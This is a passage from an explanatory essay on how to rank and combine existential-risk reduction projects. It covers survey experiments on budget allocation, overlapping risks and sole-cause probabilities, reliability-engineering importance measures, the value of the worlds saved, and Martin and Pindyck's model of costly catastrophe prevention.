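| Participants told how far money raises survival | 0.34 | 2.94 |
| Participants also told the multiplying factor | 0.40 | 3.31 |

In the first experiment, participants gave addressability about 80% of the weight it should have had, and survival chances only 27% of theirs. They had not simply misread the goal as maximising the sum of the three survival chances, because the best plan would then be to give the whole budget to the most addressable disaster, and their answers didn't fit that plan.

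The last two rows of the table come from a second experiment, which tested whether a different presentation would help. It used the same 120 problems with new participants. One group of 797 saw how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would lower the chance of it happening. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster. In the 4% and 40% example, the factors would be 2.25 and 2. Ranking the disasters by these factors gives the correct order for the first dollar, so this group had much of the calculation done for them.

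Neither presentation improved the answers, which correlated strongly with those in the first experiment (0.83 and 0.90). Participants gave even less weight to survival chances, and the correlation between their answers and the best allocations dropped from 0.74 in the first experiment to 0.52 in both new groups. About 59% of those who saw the multiplying factors failed the check question, compared with about a third in the other groups, so many of them probably found the factors confusing.

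The researchers conclude that presentation made very little difference, but some of their evidence is weak. One test compares the average share of the budget that a disaster received under each presentation. With three disasters, that average is always one third, so the test could not have found a difference. The correlations are better evidence, and they suggest that the new presentations may have made the answers slightly worse.

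Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete ways of dividing the budget, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of a list of separate projects. This would remove the need to compare ratios, but they have not tested this format. Their participants were members of the public, and they recommend repeating the experiments with policymakers. Professional grantmakers may do better, although a common practice in the field is to rank projects by risk reduction per dollar, which also leaves out the chance of survival.

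### Does the product matter when risks are small?

In the paper's sample problem, the three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Elga's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculated that humanity's chance of surviving all three was about 0.08% before any spending. Grilo thinks the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%, so he would add up the reductions in each risk and, ignoring diminishing returns, spend all the money where it removes the most risk per dollar.

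To defend adding the reductions, he considers two risks with probabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, and projects that lower them by *d*₁ and *d*₂. The chance of survival then rises by

(1 − *r*₂)*d*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*d*₂ + *d*₁*d*₂

If neither risk is above 10%, both brackets lie between 0.9 and 1. The last term is tiny when the projects are small, so the total is close to *d*₁ + *d*₂. In *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities*, the blogger jefftk notes that people use the same shortcut when they add micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death).

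Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all risks are close to zero, and said that Ord notes this too, in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. For somewhat larger risks, Elga calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, removing a small amount of the first risk is worth 10% more than removing the same amount of the second. If the chance of surviving the first risk is 80%, the difference is about 24%. He concluded that the difference is modest for survival chances above 90%.

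In August 2025, Elga added Appendix D to his post as a reference for the effect. *A critique of The Precipice*, by the four critics who faulted Ord on tractability, calls his mathematics of combining risks very solid.

If humanity faces independent risks of 90% and 10%, its chance of survival is 9%. Eliminating the larger risk raises that chance by 81 percentage points, and eliminating the smaller one raises it by 1 point. The larger risk is nine times as likely, but eliminating it adds 81 times as much to the chance of survival. If the risks are 9% and 1%, the larger one is again nine times as likely, but eliminating it adds only 9.8 times as much.

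The cost of splitting a budget badly also depends on how large the risks are:

| Survival chances at the start | Points the whole budget adds to either chance | Best split | Chance of surviving both: best split | Even split | All on the safer risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 40% | 50 | 86/14 | 22.1% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| 60% and 70% | 25 | 70/30 | 60.1% | 59.8% | 57.0% |
| 90% and 97% | 2 | 100/0 | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.1% |

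In the top row, a funder who chooses the wrong risk loses almost all of the benefit the money could have achieved, compared with about 7% in the bottom row.

The bottom row also shows that a small funder should concentrate its money if returns are linear. Its ratios are 45 and 48.5, so the first risk should receive three and a half times the funder's whole budget before the second gets anything. Grilo's advice to put everything into one risk therefore agrees with the formula when the budget is small. The two methods can choose different risks, but when both risks are 10% or less, this happens only if the project on the smaller risk removes more risk than the other project, but less than about 11% more.

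Ord's estimate for AI, 1 in 10, is at Grilo's threshold. If Ord's figures are correct, removing a percentage point of AI risk is worth about 11% more than removing a point of nuclear risk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports his warning that the estimates are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. An 11% correction is negligible when the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, so anyone who accepts estimates like Ord's can safely use ordinary scores to rank independent risks.

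Simple addition can still exaggerate how much good the money does when there are many risks. Ten independent risks of 10% each leave a 35% chance of survival, and eliminating one of them adds 3.9 points, rather than the 10 that simple addition gives. This doesn't affect the order of the risks, because the exaggeration is the same for each of them. The exaggeration would matter to a foundation choosing between reducing existential risk and, say, treating malaria.

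### Very high estimates of one risk

The product matters much more to people who think that AI will probably end humanity. A forum post, *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, applies the same rule to choosing a career. Its example has a 90% risk from AI, a 10% risk from biology and a 1% risk from asteroids. A person should choose the career with the highest value of *d* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *d* is how much the career would lower it. With these figures, a career in biosecurity would be better than one in AI safety only if it removed more than nine times as many percentage points of risk. For asteroids the multiple is 9.9.

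Two people who put the AI risk at 90% and 10% can therefore agree on how much each project reduces the risk it targets and still fund different projects. If a biosecurity project removes three times as much risk as an AI project, the first person should fund the AI project and the second should fund the biosecurity project.

Most people are unsure which of these estimates is closer to the truth. Jonas shows in the post that this uncertainty changes little if it is independent across risks, because a person can use the average values of *p* and *d*. Someone who thinks the AI risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18% should treat it as 10%. The result still holds if *p* and *d* depend on each other within one risk, for example if AI is harder to make safe in exactly the cases where it is more dangerous.

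A commenter objected that some uncertainty is shared across risks, such as uncertainty about recovery from a collapse. Jonas replied that uncertainty about AI is probably unrelated to uncertainty about pandemics. That is hard to accept for anyone who expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build.

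## How the ranking changes when risks overlap

If AI makes biological weapons easier to build, many of the scenarios in which AI would end humanity are also ones in which an engineered pandemic would. Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk then gives the wrong overall chance of survival, and a grant to reduce either risk may do less good than it seems to. The rule that replaces this multiplication uses, for each risk, the probability that only that catastrophe would strike.

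### What eliminating one risk saves

For every way the century could go, write down the catastrophes that would strike if none of them prevented the others. Humanity survives where the list is empty. Eliminating catastrophe A crosses it off every list, but this saves only the worlds in which A was the sole entry. A world whose list reads "A and C" still ends with C. Total risk therefore falls by A's sole-cause probability, which is

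P(A) × P(no other catastrophe would strike, given that A would)

The first factor is A's marginal probability, and the second is a discount for overlap. If the risks are independent, learning that A would strike doesn't change the odds for the others, so the second factor is the product of the chances of surviving each of them, as in the product rule. Positive dependence makes this factor smaller and lowers the value of eliminating A alone. Negative dependence makes it larger, up to 1 for a catastrophe that excludes all the others. If Miller is right that humanity faces at most one of hostile AI and the great filter, overlap between the two doesn't reduce the value of eliminating either.

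With only two risks, overlap never changes which one is better to eliminate, because it reduces the benefit of eliminating either one by the same amount. In the earlier example of a pandemic (20%) and a nuclear winter (10%), the sole-cause probabilities are 18% and 8% if the risks are independent, and 15% and 5% if great-power war is a shared cause. The gap is 10 points in both cases, but the ratio changes, which can change the ranking when projects differ in how well they work. Suppose one grant could prevent a tenth of the pandemics and another could prevent a quarter of the nuclear winters. If the risks are independent, the pandemic grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1.8 points and the nuclear grant lowers it by 2.0. With the shared cause, the reductions are 1.5 and 1.25 points, so the pandemic grant is better.

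With three or more risks, even the joint probabilities for every pair may not be enough. Suppose three catastrophes depend on two coin tosses. The first strikes if the first coin lands heads, the second if the second coin lands heads, and the third if the coins differ. Each has a probability of 50%, and any two are independent. But exactly one catastrophe never occurs, so eliminating any one of them saves nothing, whereas the product rule would give 12.5%. Real risks are unlikely to follow such an exact pattern, but an analyst with all 45 pairwise probabilities for ten risks could still misjudge what eliminating one of them would save.

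### Four risks, two of which overlap

Suppose risks A and C each have a 10% probability, and the probability that both occur is 9%. Risks B and D each have a 5% probability and don't overlap with any other risk.

| Catastrophes that would strike | Share of worlds |
|---|---|
| A and C | 9% |
| A only | 1% |
| C only | 1% |
| B only | 5% |
| D only | 5% |
| None | 79% |

Total risk is 21%. Eliminating several risks saves every world whose listed risks are all among those eliminated, so eliminating A and C saves 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 percentage points. The last column of the next table shows the savings if the four risks were independent but had the same marginal probabilities.

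| Risks eliminated | Points saved with overlap | Points saved under independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8.1 |
| B | 5 | 3.8 |
| A and B | 6 | 12.4 |
| B and D | 10 | 7.9 |
| A and C | 11 | 17.1 |
| A, B and D | 11 | 16.9 |
| A, B and C | 16 | 21.9 |

With money for one project, the best choice is to eliminate B or D, which are equally good. With money for two, the best choice is A and C, even though neither is the best single project. A funder who chooses one project at a time and starts with B would then add D, because D saves 5 more points and A only 1. B and D together save one point less than A and C. With money for a third project, the same funder would add A or C and save 11 points in total, while the best set of three saves 16.

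In this example, the best single project is not part of the best pair. An index rule, which scores each risk separately, cannot select both correctly because it produces a single ranking, so the project it picks with money for one is also in the pair it picks with money for two. Ranking by marginal probability finds the right pair but the wrong single project, while ranking by sole-cause probability finds the right single project but the wrong pair. If the risks were independent, this problem would not arise, because A and C would be the two best projects individually and also the best pair.

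The trouble arises because eliminating A and eliminating C are complements, so each raises the value of the other. Once C is gone, A is the only catastrophe in every world where it would strike, so eliminating A saves 10 points instead of 1.

The same mistake can happen when A and C overlap by less than 9 points out of 10. B is the best single choice whenever they overlap by more than 5 points, but A and C remain the best pair unless they overlap completely. A more moderate overlap can make the mistake worse. If both would strike in 6% of worlds, eliminating A and C saves 14 points, while the step-by-step funder saves only 10.

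Few grants eliminate a risk, however, and for smaller projects the conclusion is almost the opposite. Suppose each project prevents a tenth of the cases of its catastrophe, and the projects succeed independently of each other. Work on A and C saves 0.1 points in the worlds where only A would strike and 0.1 where only C would. Where both would strike, both projects have to succeed. That happens 1% of the time and saves another 0.09 points. The total is 0.29 points, against 1 point for work on B and D. With the original overlap of 9 points, A and C become the better pair only if each project prevents more than about 89% of the cases of its catastrophe. With an overlap of 6 points, the threshold is about a third.

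A small funder can therefore usually ignore the pairs and rank projects by multiplying the share of the catastrophe each would prevent by that catastrophe's sole-cause probability. The exception is when projects tend to succeed together. If the work on A and C depended on the same inspection treaty, and the treaty had a 10% chance of holding, the two projects together would save 1.1 points, slightly more than B and D.

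### Which grant to make first

Suppose the funder can eliminate one risk today and may have the money to eliminate another later. Starting with A saves 11 points if the later money arrives, because the funder then eliminates C, but only 1 point if it doesn't. Starting with B saves 10 points if the money arrives and 5 if it doesn't. If the chance of the later money is *m*, the expected savings are 1 + 10*m* points for A and 5 + 5*m* for B. Starting with A is better only if *m* is above 80%.

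The wait between the grants also matters. While the funder waits, A alone gives very little protection, because C would still end most of the worlds that A would have ended. Let *r* be the share of the century's risk that still lies ahead when the second project takes effect. Assume also that where A and C would both strike, both would do so before that date or both after it. A is then the better start only if

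*m* × *r* > 80%

Suppose the second grant has a 90% chance of arriving and the risk is spread evenly over a century. If the grant takes effect after ten years, the product of that chance and the share of the risk still ahead is 81%, and A is barely ahead. If it takes effect after fifteen years, the product is about 77% and the funder should start with B. A funder who is unsure of next decade's budget, or who thinks the coming decade is unusually dangerous, should usually start with the project that gives the most protection by itself.

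Other funders' plans also affect the ranking. If another foundation has firmly committed to eliminating C, then A is worth 10 points and becomes the best first grant. But two foundations with one project each, deciding separately, would choose B and D, because neither would want to pay for A and then find that nobody had dealt with C. A binding pledge from either foundation to deal with A or C would therefore be valuable even before it paid for any research. The complete budget plans that Elga and his co-authors want funders to see would also help, because a list of single projects makes A and C look like poor investments even though they are the best pair available.

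### Importance measures in reliability engineering

Engineers face a similar choice when they decide which part of a system to improve. The simplest case is a series system, which fails as soon as any component fails. Catastrophes that could each end humanity have the same structure, because humanity must survive all of them, just as a series system needs every component to work.

*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) describes a series system of three independent components with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96, which give the system a reliability of about 0.90. Birnbaum's measure, proposed in the 1960s, is how much the system's reliability rises per unit rise in a component's reliability. In a series system, this equals the product of the other components' reliabilities, which here is 0.950, 0.912 and 0.941 respectively. The least reliable component matters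 most, as it does under the product rule.

Nuclear engineers needed measures for whole plants. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defined measures that compare the present risk with the risk if a safety feature failed for certain or worked perfectly. Present risk minus the risk with a perfect feature is the sole-cause probability, if "perfect" means that the catastrophe can't happen. Some of the standard measures for A and B in the four-risk example are:

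| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Present risk minus risk if eliminated | 1 point | 5 points |
| Fussell-Vesely importance: that difference as a share of present risk | 5% | 24% |
| Risk reduction worth: present risk ÷ risk if eliminated | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Risk achievement worth: risk if certain to strike ÷ present risk | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Risk achievement worth can't rank existential risks. It scores each one by how much total risk would rise if that catastrophe were certain, and total risk would rise to 100% for all of them. The measure is much more informative for a power plant, which can usually survive the failure of one pump. NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* lists risk achievement worth and Fussell-Vesely importance as the commonly used measures, and Birnbaum importance as occasionally used.

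Fussell-Vesely importance also has an older definition, the share of system failures to which the component contributes. For small independent risks the two definitions nearly agree, but with overlap they can differ widely. A would strike in 10 of the 21 points of total risk, so it scores 48% on the older definition instead of 5%. Anyone who applies this measure to catastrophes therefore needs to know which definition they are using. *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) still treats dependence between events as one of the issues in calculating the measure.

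A related mistake is to confuse learning that a catastrophe won't happen with preventing it. In the example, humanity survives in 79% of all worlds, but in 88% of the worlds where A would not strike, because C is rare there too. Learning that A won't strike raises the estimated chance of survival by about 9 points, and learning the same about B raises it by about 4. Preventing A gains only 1 point because it leaves C as likely as before. A funder who asks forecasters how likely humanity is to survive *given* that there is no engineered pandemic will get an estimate that reflects the 9-point difference, although the grant would raise the chance of survival by only 1 point.

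Some importance measures are designed to show how much an observer can learn about a system from one component. Arriaza, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components*, score a component by the share of the variation in the system's lifetime that the component's lifetime explains. They want to predict when the system will fail, and the index gives the best estimate from a single component. The same calculation applied to survival gives A 42% and B 20%, although eliminating B saves five times as much as eliminating A. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) also scores components by how much knowing their state reduces uncertainty about the system. Both approaches could help a funder decide which risk to study or monitor, but they don't show which risk to reduce.

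Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, match the importance measure to the task, such as finding a plant's weak points or deciding where to send maintenance crews. Total risk alone doesn't determine which component to improve first. Arriaza and colleagues describe two four-component systems that have the same overall reliability at every moment but different structures, so the best component to duplicate isn't always the same in both.

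Birnbaum's lifetime measure originally assumed independent components, but later researchers extended it and similar measures to dependent ones. For a funder, the most useful addition is joint importance, which is the gain from fixing two components together minus the gains from fixing each alone. For A and C it is 11 − 1 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 0.9 points if the risks were independent. For B and D it is zero. A step-by-step funder is likely to miss pairs with high joint importance.

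### Backups, and catastrophes that are fatal only together

Engineers worry about common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components, such as a flood that stops both of a plant's backup generators. If two generators each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. If nine in ten failures of one come with a failure of the other, both fail 9% of the time, so the second generator adds almost no protection. The same overlap between A and C lowers total risk, because the chance that at least one of them strikes falls from 19% to 11%. The effects differ because the plant loses power only if both generators fail, while either catastrophe is enough to end humanity.

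That last assumption may be wrong. Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, notes that extinctions of other animals often have many causes, and considers cases in which humanity would survive either of two events but not both. For example, a nuclear war might cut the population, and a pandemic might then kill the survivors. The sole-cause rule fails here because preventing either event is enough to prevent extinction.

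Suppose humanity could survive either A or C alone, but not both. Total risk is then 19%, with 9 points from A and C together and 5 each from B and D. Eliminating A saves 9 points instead of 1, so A and C tie as the best single choice. Eliminating C as well saves nothing more, so the two projects are now substitutes, with a joint importance of −9. The best pair is one of A and C plus one of B and D, which saves 14 points.

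Both versions of the example have the same probabilities for A and C and the same overlap between them, so whether A is the best or the worst first grant depends entirely on whether either catastrophe would be fatal alone. For nuclear war and most pandemics this is very unclear, because it depends on how well the survivors would recover. Research on recovery from a collapse could therefore change the order of funding without changing any estimate of how likely each disaster is.

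### What the saved world would be like

So far every saved world has counted equally. The economist Philip Trammell questioned this assumption in a 2018 forum post, *Which World Gets Saved*, before the Forethought Foundation did. He reported that neither MacAskill nor Ord had thought of the issue before he discussed it with them.

His argument starts from the fact that a grant makes a difference only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. The worlds that a grant against nuclear war saves were heading for nuclear war, and they probably contain more aggressive people or worse institutions than average. An asteroid, by contrast, is as likely to hit a peaceful civilisation as a violent one.

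Let B be an asteroid impact and D a nuclear war. Under the sole-cause rule, they tie at 5 points each. But suppose nobody knows whether people can become permanently peaceful or will always be prone to violence.

| | Lastingly peaceful | Always prone to violence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of worlds | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of B (asteroid) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of D (nuclear war) | 2% | 14% |
| Value of the future if humanity survives | 100 | 20 |

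Eliminating the asteroid risk saves 5 points, of which 3.75 are peaceful worlds and 1.25 are violent ones, so the project is worth 4.0. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war also saves 5 points, but 1.5 are peaceful worlds and 3.5 are violent ones, so that project is worth only 2.2, or 45% less.

Trammell also considers the extreme case in which a violent future would be worse than no future. With the same probabilities, eliminating nuclear war would do more harm than good if a violent future is worth less than about −43. Nuclear war would then be what he calls a "fuse", ending civilisations that would otherwise produce enormous suffering. He offers this as a possibility, not as a reason to stop trying to prevent nuclear war, and the argument for a discount doesn't depend on it.

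The method of prevention matters as well as the risk. A shelter stocked with food saves a world only after bombs have destroyed most of it. A programme that lowers the risk of war by making people more compassionate tends to save good worlds because, as Trammell points out in the comments, it prevents the war only if it succeeds in changing people.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) provides a formula that separates the two effects. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with the subscript *x* for an action and *b* for doing nothing:

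gain = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first term is the value of making survival more likely, and the second is the change in what survival is worth. If nuclear war were the only risk in the example, eliminating it would give 4.1 in the first term and −1.9 in the second, for the same total of 2.2. The second term is negative because the newly saved worlds lower the average value of survival, not because preventing the war makes any future worse. In a different case from the same article, the intervention does make the future worse. A world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% less valuable if humanity survives.

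The importance of Trammell's argument therefore depends on how much surviving futures vary in value. If nearly all are about equally good, the second term is close to zero and a funder can go back to counting points of risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers several arguments that likely futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless, and finds none convincing.

Analysts risk counting the same thing twice. A future worth 20 out of 100 has lost most of its potential, so many people would call permanent violence an existential catastrophe. On that definition, nuclear war overlaps heavily with another catastrophe, and its sole-cause probability is only 1.5 points, compared with 3.75 for the asteroid. An analyst who has already made this correction shouldn't also mark down the same worlds for being violent. The same applies to a commenter's example of bioterrorism. If a grant stops an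 attack that would have ended humanity, somebody wanted to carry it out and had the means, and may try again with another technology. That is a good reason to prefer defences that work against many kinds of attack, but the joint probabilities should already include this evidence about other risks.

### Objections to discounting the saved world

A commenter in December 2018 objected that the argument assumes a fixed human nature. Someone who starts a nuclear war may be reacting to unusual circumstances, or may be unlike most people. Even if violent tendencies are common now, culture strongly influences behaviour, and social science and perhaps biology may offer ways to change it over the coming centuries. A war that nearly happened would then be strong evidence about the present but weak evidence about the distant future, where most of the value lies. The commenter compared giving weight to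 the argument with letting a child keep a gun because an accident would show the child had always been reckless.

Trammell accepted this as a good reply to his example, but noted that something other than psychology, such as the course of technology, could link a risk to the value of the future. The commenter thought that most such links would ultimately depend on human behaviour, which people can change. The objection makes the discount smaller but does not remove it. If half of the violent worlds later became peaceful, the average value of a violent world would rise from 20 to 60. Eliminating nuclear war would then be worth 3.6 and eliminating the asteroid 4.5, so eliminating nuclear war would be worth 20% less instead of 45% less.

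Another commenter pointed out that many catastrophes would be accidents, which are weak evidence of how violent people are. Trammell conceded that, for this reason, work on nuclear weapons might differ little from work on asteroids. If half of the nuclear risk in the example came from accidents equally likely in both kinds of world, eliminating it would be worth 3.1. Accidents may still be evidence of careless institutions, which would also be a bad sign for the future.

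The same commenter asked why the decision to fund prevention shouldn't itself count as good news, since people who work to restrain malicious actors may keep doing so. The answer depends on whether an act should be judged partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world, as in evidential decision theory, or only by what it brings about, as in causal decision theory. Trammell declined to take a side. The dispute resembles the earlier distinction between learning that A won't strike and preventing it. A funder who wants to know what the money will change has reason to leave out this sort of good news.

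One commenter replied more broadly that the long-run value of the future depends mostly on general facts, such as people's tendency to seek what makes them happier, and hardly at all on which catastrophe humanity narrowly escaped. The commenter expected careful analysis to support simply minimising existential risk. Trammell thought this quite possible, but wanted people to do the analysis before relying on the result. They agreed that some people could think about the question while most worked on preventing catastrophes.

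A funder also may not learn much by studying the question further. One reader guessed that the argument would favour work on AI over work on nuclear war, but doubted it deserved more than a few days of study, because it soon leads to questions such as whether a society recovering from a biological attack would build a better or worse future. Lukas Gloor commented in 2022 that he had often used this kind of reasoning but wasn't sure it had ever given him a useful conclusion. The discounts in the worked example are all smaller than a factor of two, while published estimates of the risk from nuclear war differ by a factor of more than a million. Unless a funder thinks some futures in which humanity survives would be worse than extinction, the argument is useful for little more than choosing between risks that are already nearly level.

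## Choosing a set of projects when each one is costly

Research on a catastrophe costs the world almost nothing, but acting on the results may take a noticeable share of everyone's income, for example if ports have to inspect every shipping container for nuclear weapons. Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that society should choose projects of this size as a set instead of working down a list. They assume that catastrophes strike independently, so overlap between the risks doesn't affect the choice. The projects are linked because each one is large enough to change total consumption (everything people buy and use), which changes the value of the next project.

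Their simplest example has two disasters that are certain to happen later, each of which would halve consumption. If society faced only one of them, it would give up as much as 33% of its consumption, now and later, to avert it. If it also expected the other, it would give up 40%, because a loss hurts more when people already expect to be poor. It would give up 60% to avert both, which is less than the sum of the two 40% figures. Suppose averting each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Either project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, since society would give up 40% for it. But once society has averted one disaster, averting the other is worth only 33% of what people have left, so the best policy is to avert exactly one.

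### The model

In the full model, consumption per person grows steadily until a catastrophe strikes. Each type of catastrophe strikes at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year, and can do so repeatedly. Each strike permanently removes a random share of consumption.

The value people get from consumption *C* is *C*^(1−η) ÷ (1−η), where η measures risk aversion. When η is 2, this is −1/*C*, so a fall in consumption from 100 to 50 loses people about as much value as a fall from 50 to 33. Martin and Pindyck mostly assume that η is above 1, since work in finance and macroeconomics usually puts it between 2 and 5. People also discount the future at a fixed yearly rate, because they are impatient.

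Two numbers describe each project. Willingness to pay, *w*, is the largest share of consumption society would give up forever to eliminate one type of catastrophe while the others remain. The cost, τ, is the share it would actually have to give up forever. The model converts both into changes in wellbeing:

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−η) − 1

*K* = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The benefits add up, because eliminating a type of catastrophe simply removes one term from a sum of expected losses. The costs multiply, because each project takes a share of the consumption that the others have left. Society should therefore choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

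*V* = (1 + sum of *B*) ÷ product of (1 + *K*)

*V* is 1 if society does nothing. With η at 2, a *V* of 1.2 is as good as averting nothing but raising consumption by 20% forever.

Suppose society faces six identical catastrophes, with η at 2, *w* at 20% and τ at 12%. Then *B* is 0.25 and *K* is about 0.136. *V* is the product of the two middle columns.

| Catastrophes averted | 1 + sum of *B* | Consumption left after costs | *V* |
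|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 88.0% | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 77.4% | 1.162 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 68.1% | 1.193 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 60.0% | 1.199 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 52.8% | 1.187 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 46.4% | 1.161 |

Each project is worth far more than it costs when judged alone, yet society should avert only four of the catastrophes. An extra project is worthwhile only if its ratio of *B* to *K* exceeds 1 plus the sum of *B* for the projects already chosen. Here the ratio is 1.83, which exceeds the 1.75 required for the fourth project but not the 2.00 required for the fifth. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2014), the working-paper version of the article, gives a simple reason to expect a result like this. With enough identical catastrophes, averting all of them would cut consumption almost to zero.

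Each catastrophe averted leaves people better off in the future, so the remaining ones do less harm and people would give up a smaller share of their consumption to avert them. Once four have been averted, averting the fifth is worth 11.1% of remaining consumption instead of 20%, which is less than its 12% cost. Martin and Pindyck explain the rising hurdle mainly by the sacrifices already made, which leave people poorer and make further sacrifices more painful. That explanation is incomplete, because in this model a rich society and a poor one would give up the same *share* of their consumption for the same protection.

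The result depends on η. If η is exactly 1, the links disappear and society should avert every catastrophe for which *w* is above τ. If η is very high, it should avert only the catastrophe with the highest (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − *w*). The result also depends on the form that costs take. A referee pointed out that if costs and benefits both changed the economy's growth rate, the ordinary cost-benefit test would work again. Martin and Pindyck think it is more realistic and more conventional to assume that costs reduce the level of consumption.

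### When working down a list fails

The shortcut of averting the worst catastrophe first and then deciding about the rest can lead to the wrong set of projects. Martin and Pindyck show this in an example with three catastrophes and η at 2. The first has a *w* of 50% and costs 33% to avert. The second and third each have a *w* of 37.5% and cost 20% to avert.

| Set averted | *V* |
|---|---|
| First only | 1.33 |
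| Second only | 1.28 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |
| All three | 1.37 |

A planner who chooses one project at a time starts with the first catastrophe, adds the second, and stops because adding the third would make things worse. But the best set leaves out the first. As with overlapping risks, the best single project is not in the best pair, but here the reason is the cost of the projects.

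Many small projects can also displace a large one. Suppose η is 4 and there are many small catastrophes, each with a *w* of 1% and costing 0.5% to avert. A large catastrophe with a *w* of 8% is worth averting only if doing so costs less than about 4.5%. Above that, society does better by spending the money on the small ones.

Much of this strangeness comes from treating projects as all or nothing. Martin and Pindyck also consider policies that only partly reduce a catastrophe's arrival rate. They do this by splitting the catastrophe into two types, one that the policy removes and one that stays. Removing half the arrivals gives half of *B* but is worth more than half of *w*. In the example with six catastrophes, halving the rate of one of them is worth 11.1% of consumption, and eliminating it is worth 20%.

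If reducing a risk in stages costs the same as doing it in one go, society can again choose from a ranked list. It ranks catastrophes by the score *B* ÷ ln(1 + *K*) and works down the list until the score falls below 1 plus the total benefit so far. In the example with three catastrophes, the second and third score 2.69 and the first scores 2.47. Society should avert the second and third completely and then prevent about 27% of the arrivals of the first, which gives a *V* of 1.42. The whole set of catastrophes still determines where to stop, but no longer affects the order. In practice, the method only helps with projects that are useful when partly done, such as inspecting half of a country's shipping containers, and not with projects like a vaccine factory, which is of little use half-built.

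### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven types of catastrophe, assuming that consumption grows by 2% a year and people discount the future by 2% a year. Their inputs and results follow.

| Catastrophe | Average strikes per year | Loss of consumption | Cost τ | *w* if η = 2 | *w* if η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.02 | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
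| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Each of the seven projects passes a cost-benefit test on its own, whether risk aversion (η) is 2 or 4. But with η at 2, society should avert only five of the catastrophes, leaving out the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With η at 4, it should avert pandemics, the climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism and floods. The climate catastrophe joins the set because more risk-averse people give more weight to rare but very severe losses. Bioterrorism drops out, although averting it is worth 7.9% of consumption and costs 3%.

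How much people discount the future matters about as much. With the same inputs and η still at 2, the best choice is to avert all seven if people discount the future by 0.5% a year. At 5% the best set is pandemics, nuclear terrorism, floods and storms, and at 8% it is pandemics alone.

Martin and Pindyck call the inputs speculative and largely illustrative. For nuclear terrorism they roughly average two published rates, one of which is 14 times the other. The 2% cost of averting pandemics is their own best guess, because they knew of no estimates. For bioterrorism they assume few deaths, so the loss comes mainly from panic and disrupted trade. Researchers who worry about engineered pandemics would reject that assumption. If a bioterrorist attack instead did as much harm as a natural pandemic, bioterrorism would have twice the *B* of pandemics when η is 2. When η is 4, the expected loss would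 become infinite and the model could no longer rank anything.

### Related catastrophes and lost lives

One policy may reduce two dangers, as better intelligence work could for nuclear and biological terrorism. Martin and Pindyck handle this by merging the two into one catastrophe with a combined arrival rate. With η at 4, nuclear terrorism has a *B* of 0.58 and bioterrorism 0.28, so the merged catastrophe has a *B* of 0.86. If a single 3% tax paid for both, society would avert bioterrorism after all. This method covers spillovers between projects, but it still doesn't allow for one catastrophe making another more likely.

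The 2015 article counts deaths by converting them into lost consumption. It treats the death of a given share of the population as about five times as bad as everyone losing that share of their consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020) works out this conversion in detail, starting from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much money people accept for small risks of death, such as the extra pay for a dangerous job. Estimates range from 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, and the paper mostly uses 7. With that value and η at 2, a pandemic that killed 5% of people would be as bad as a permanent 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

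Martin and Pindyck use cautious estimates of how often pandemics strike and how many people they kill, and conclude that averting them is worth more than 10% of consumption. A good part of this value comes from background risk, the other economic disasters that might strike anyway. The threat of pandemics also makes it more valuable to prevent economic disasters. The paper's method suits pandemics that kill a few per cent of people, because each person then runs only a small risk of death. Martin and Pindyck note that people might pay far more to avoid certain death than the value of a statistical life implies.

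### Hazards that change with spending or with each other

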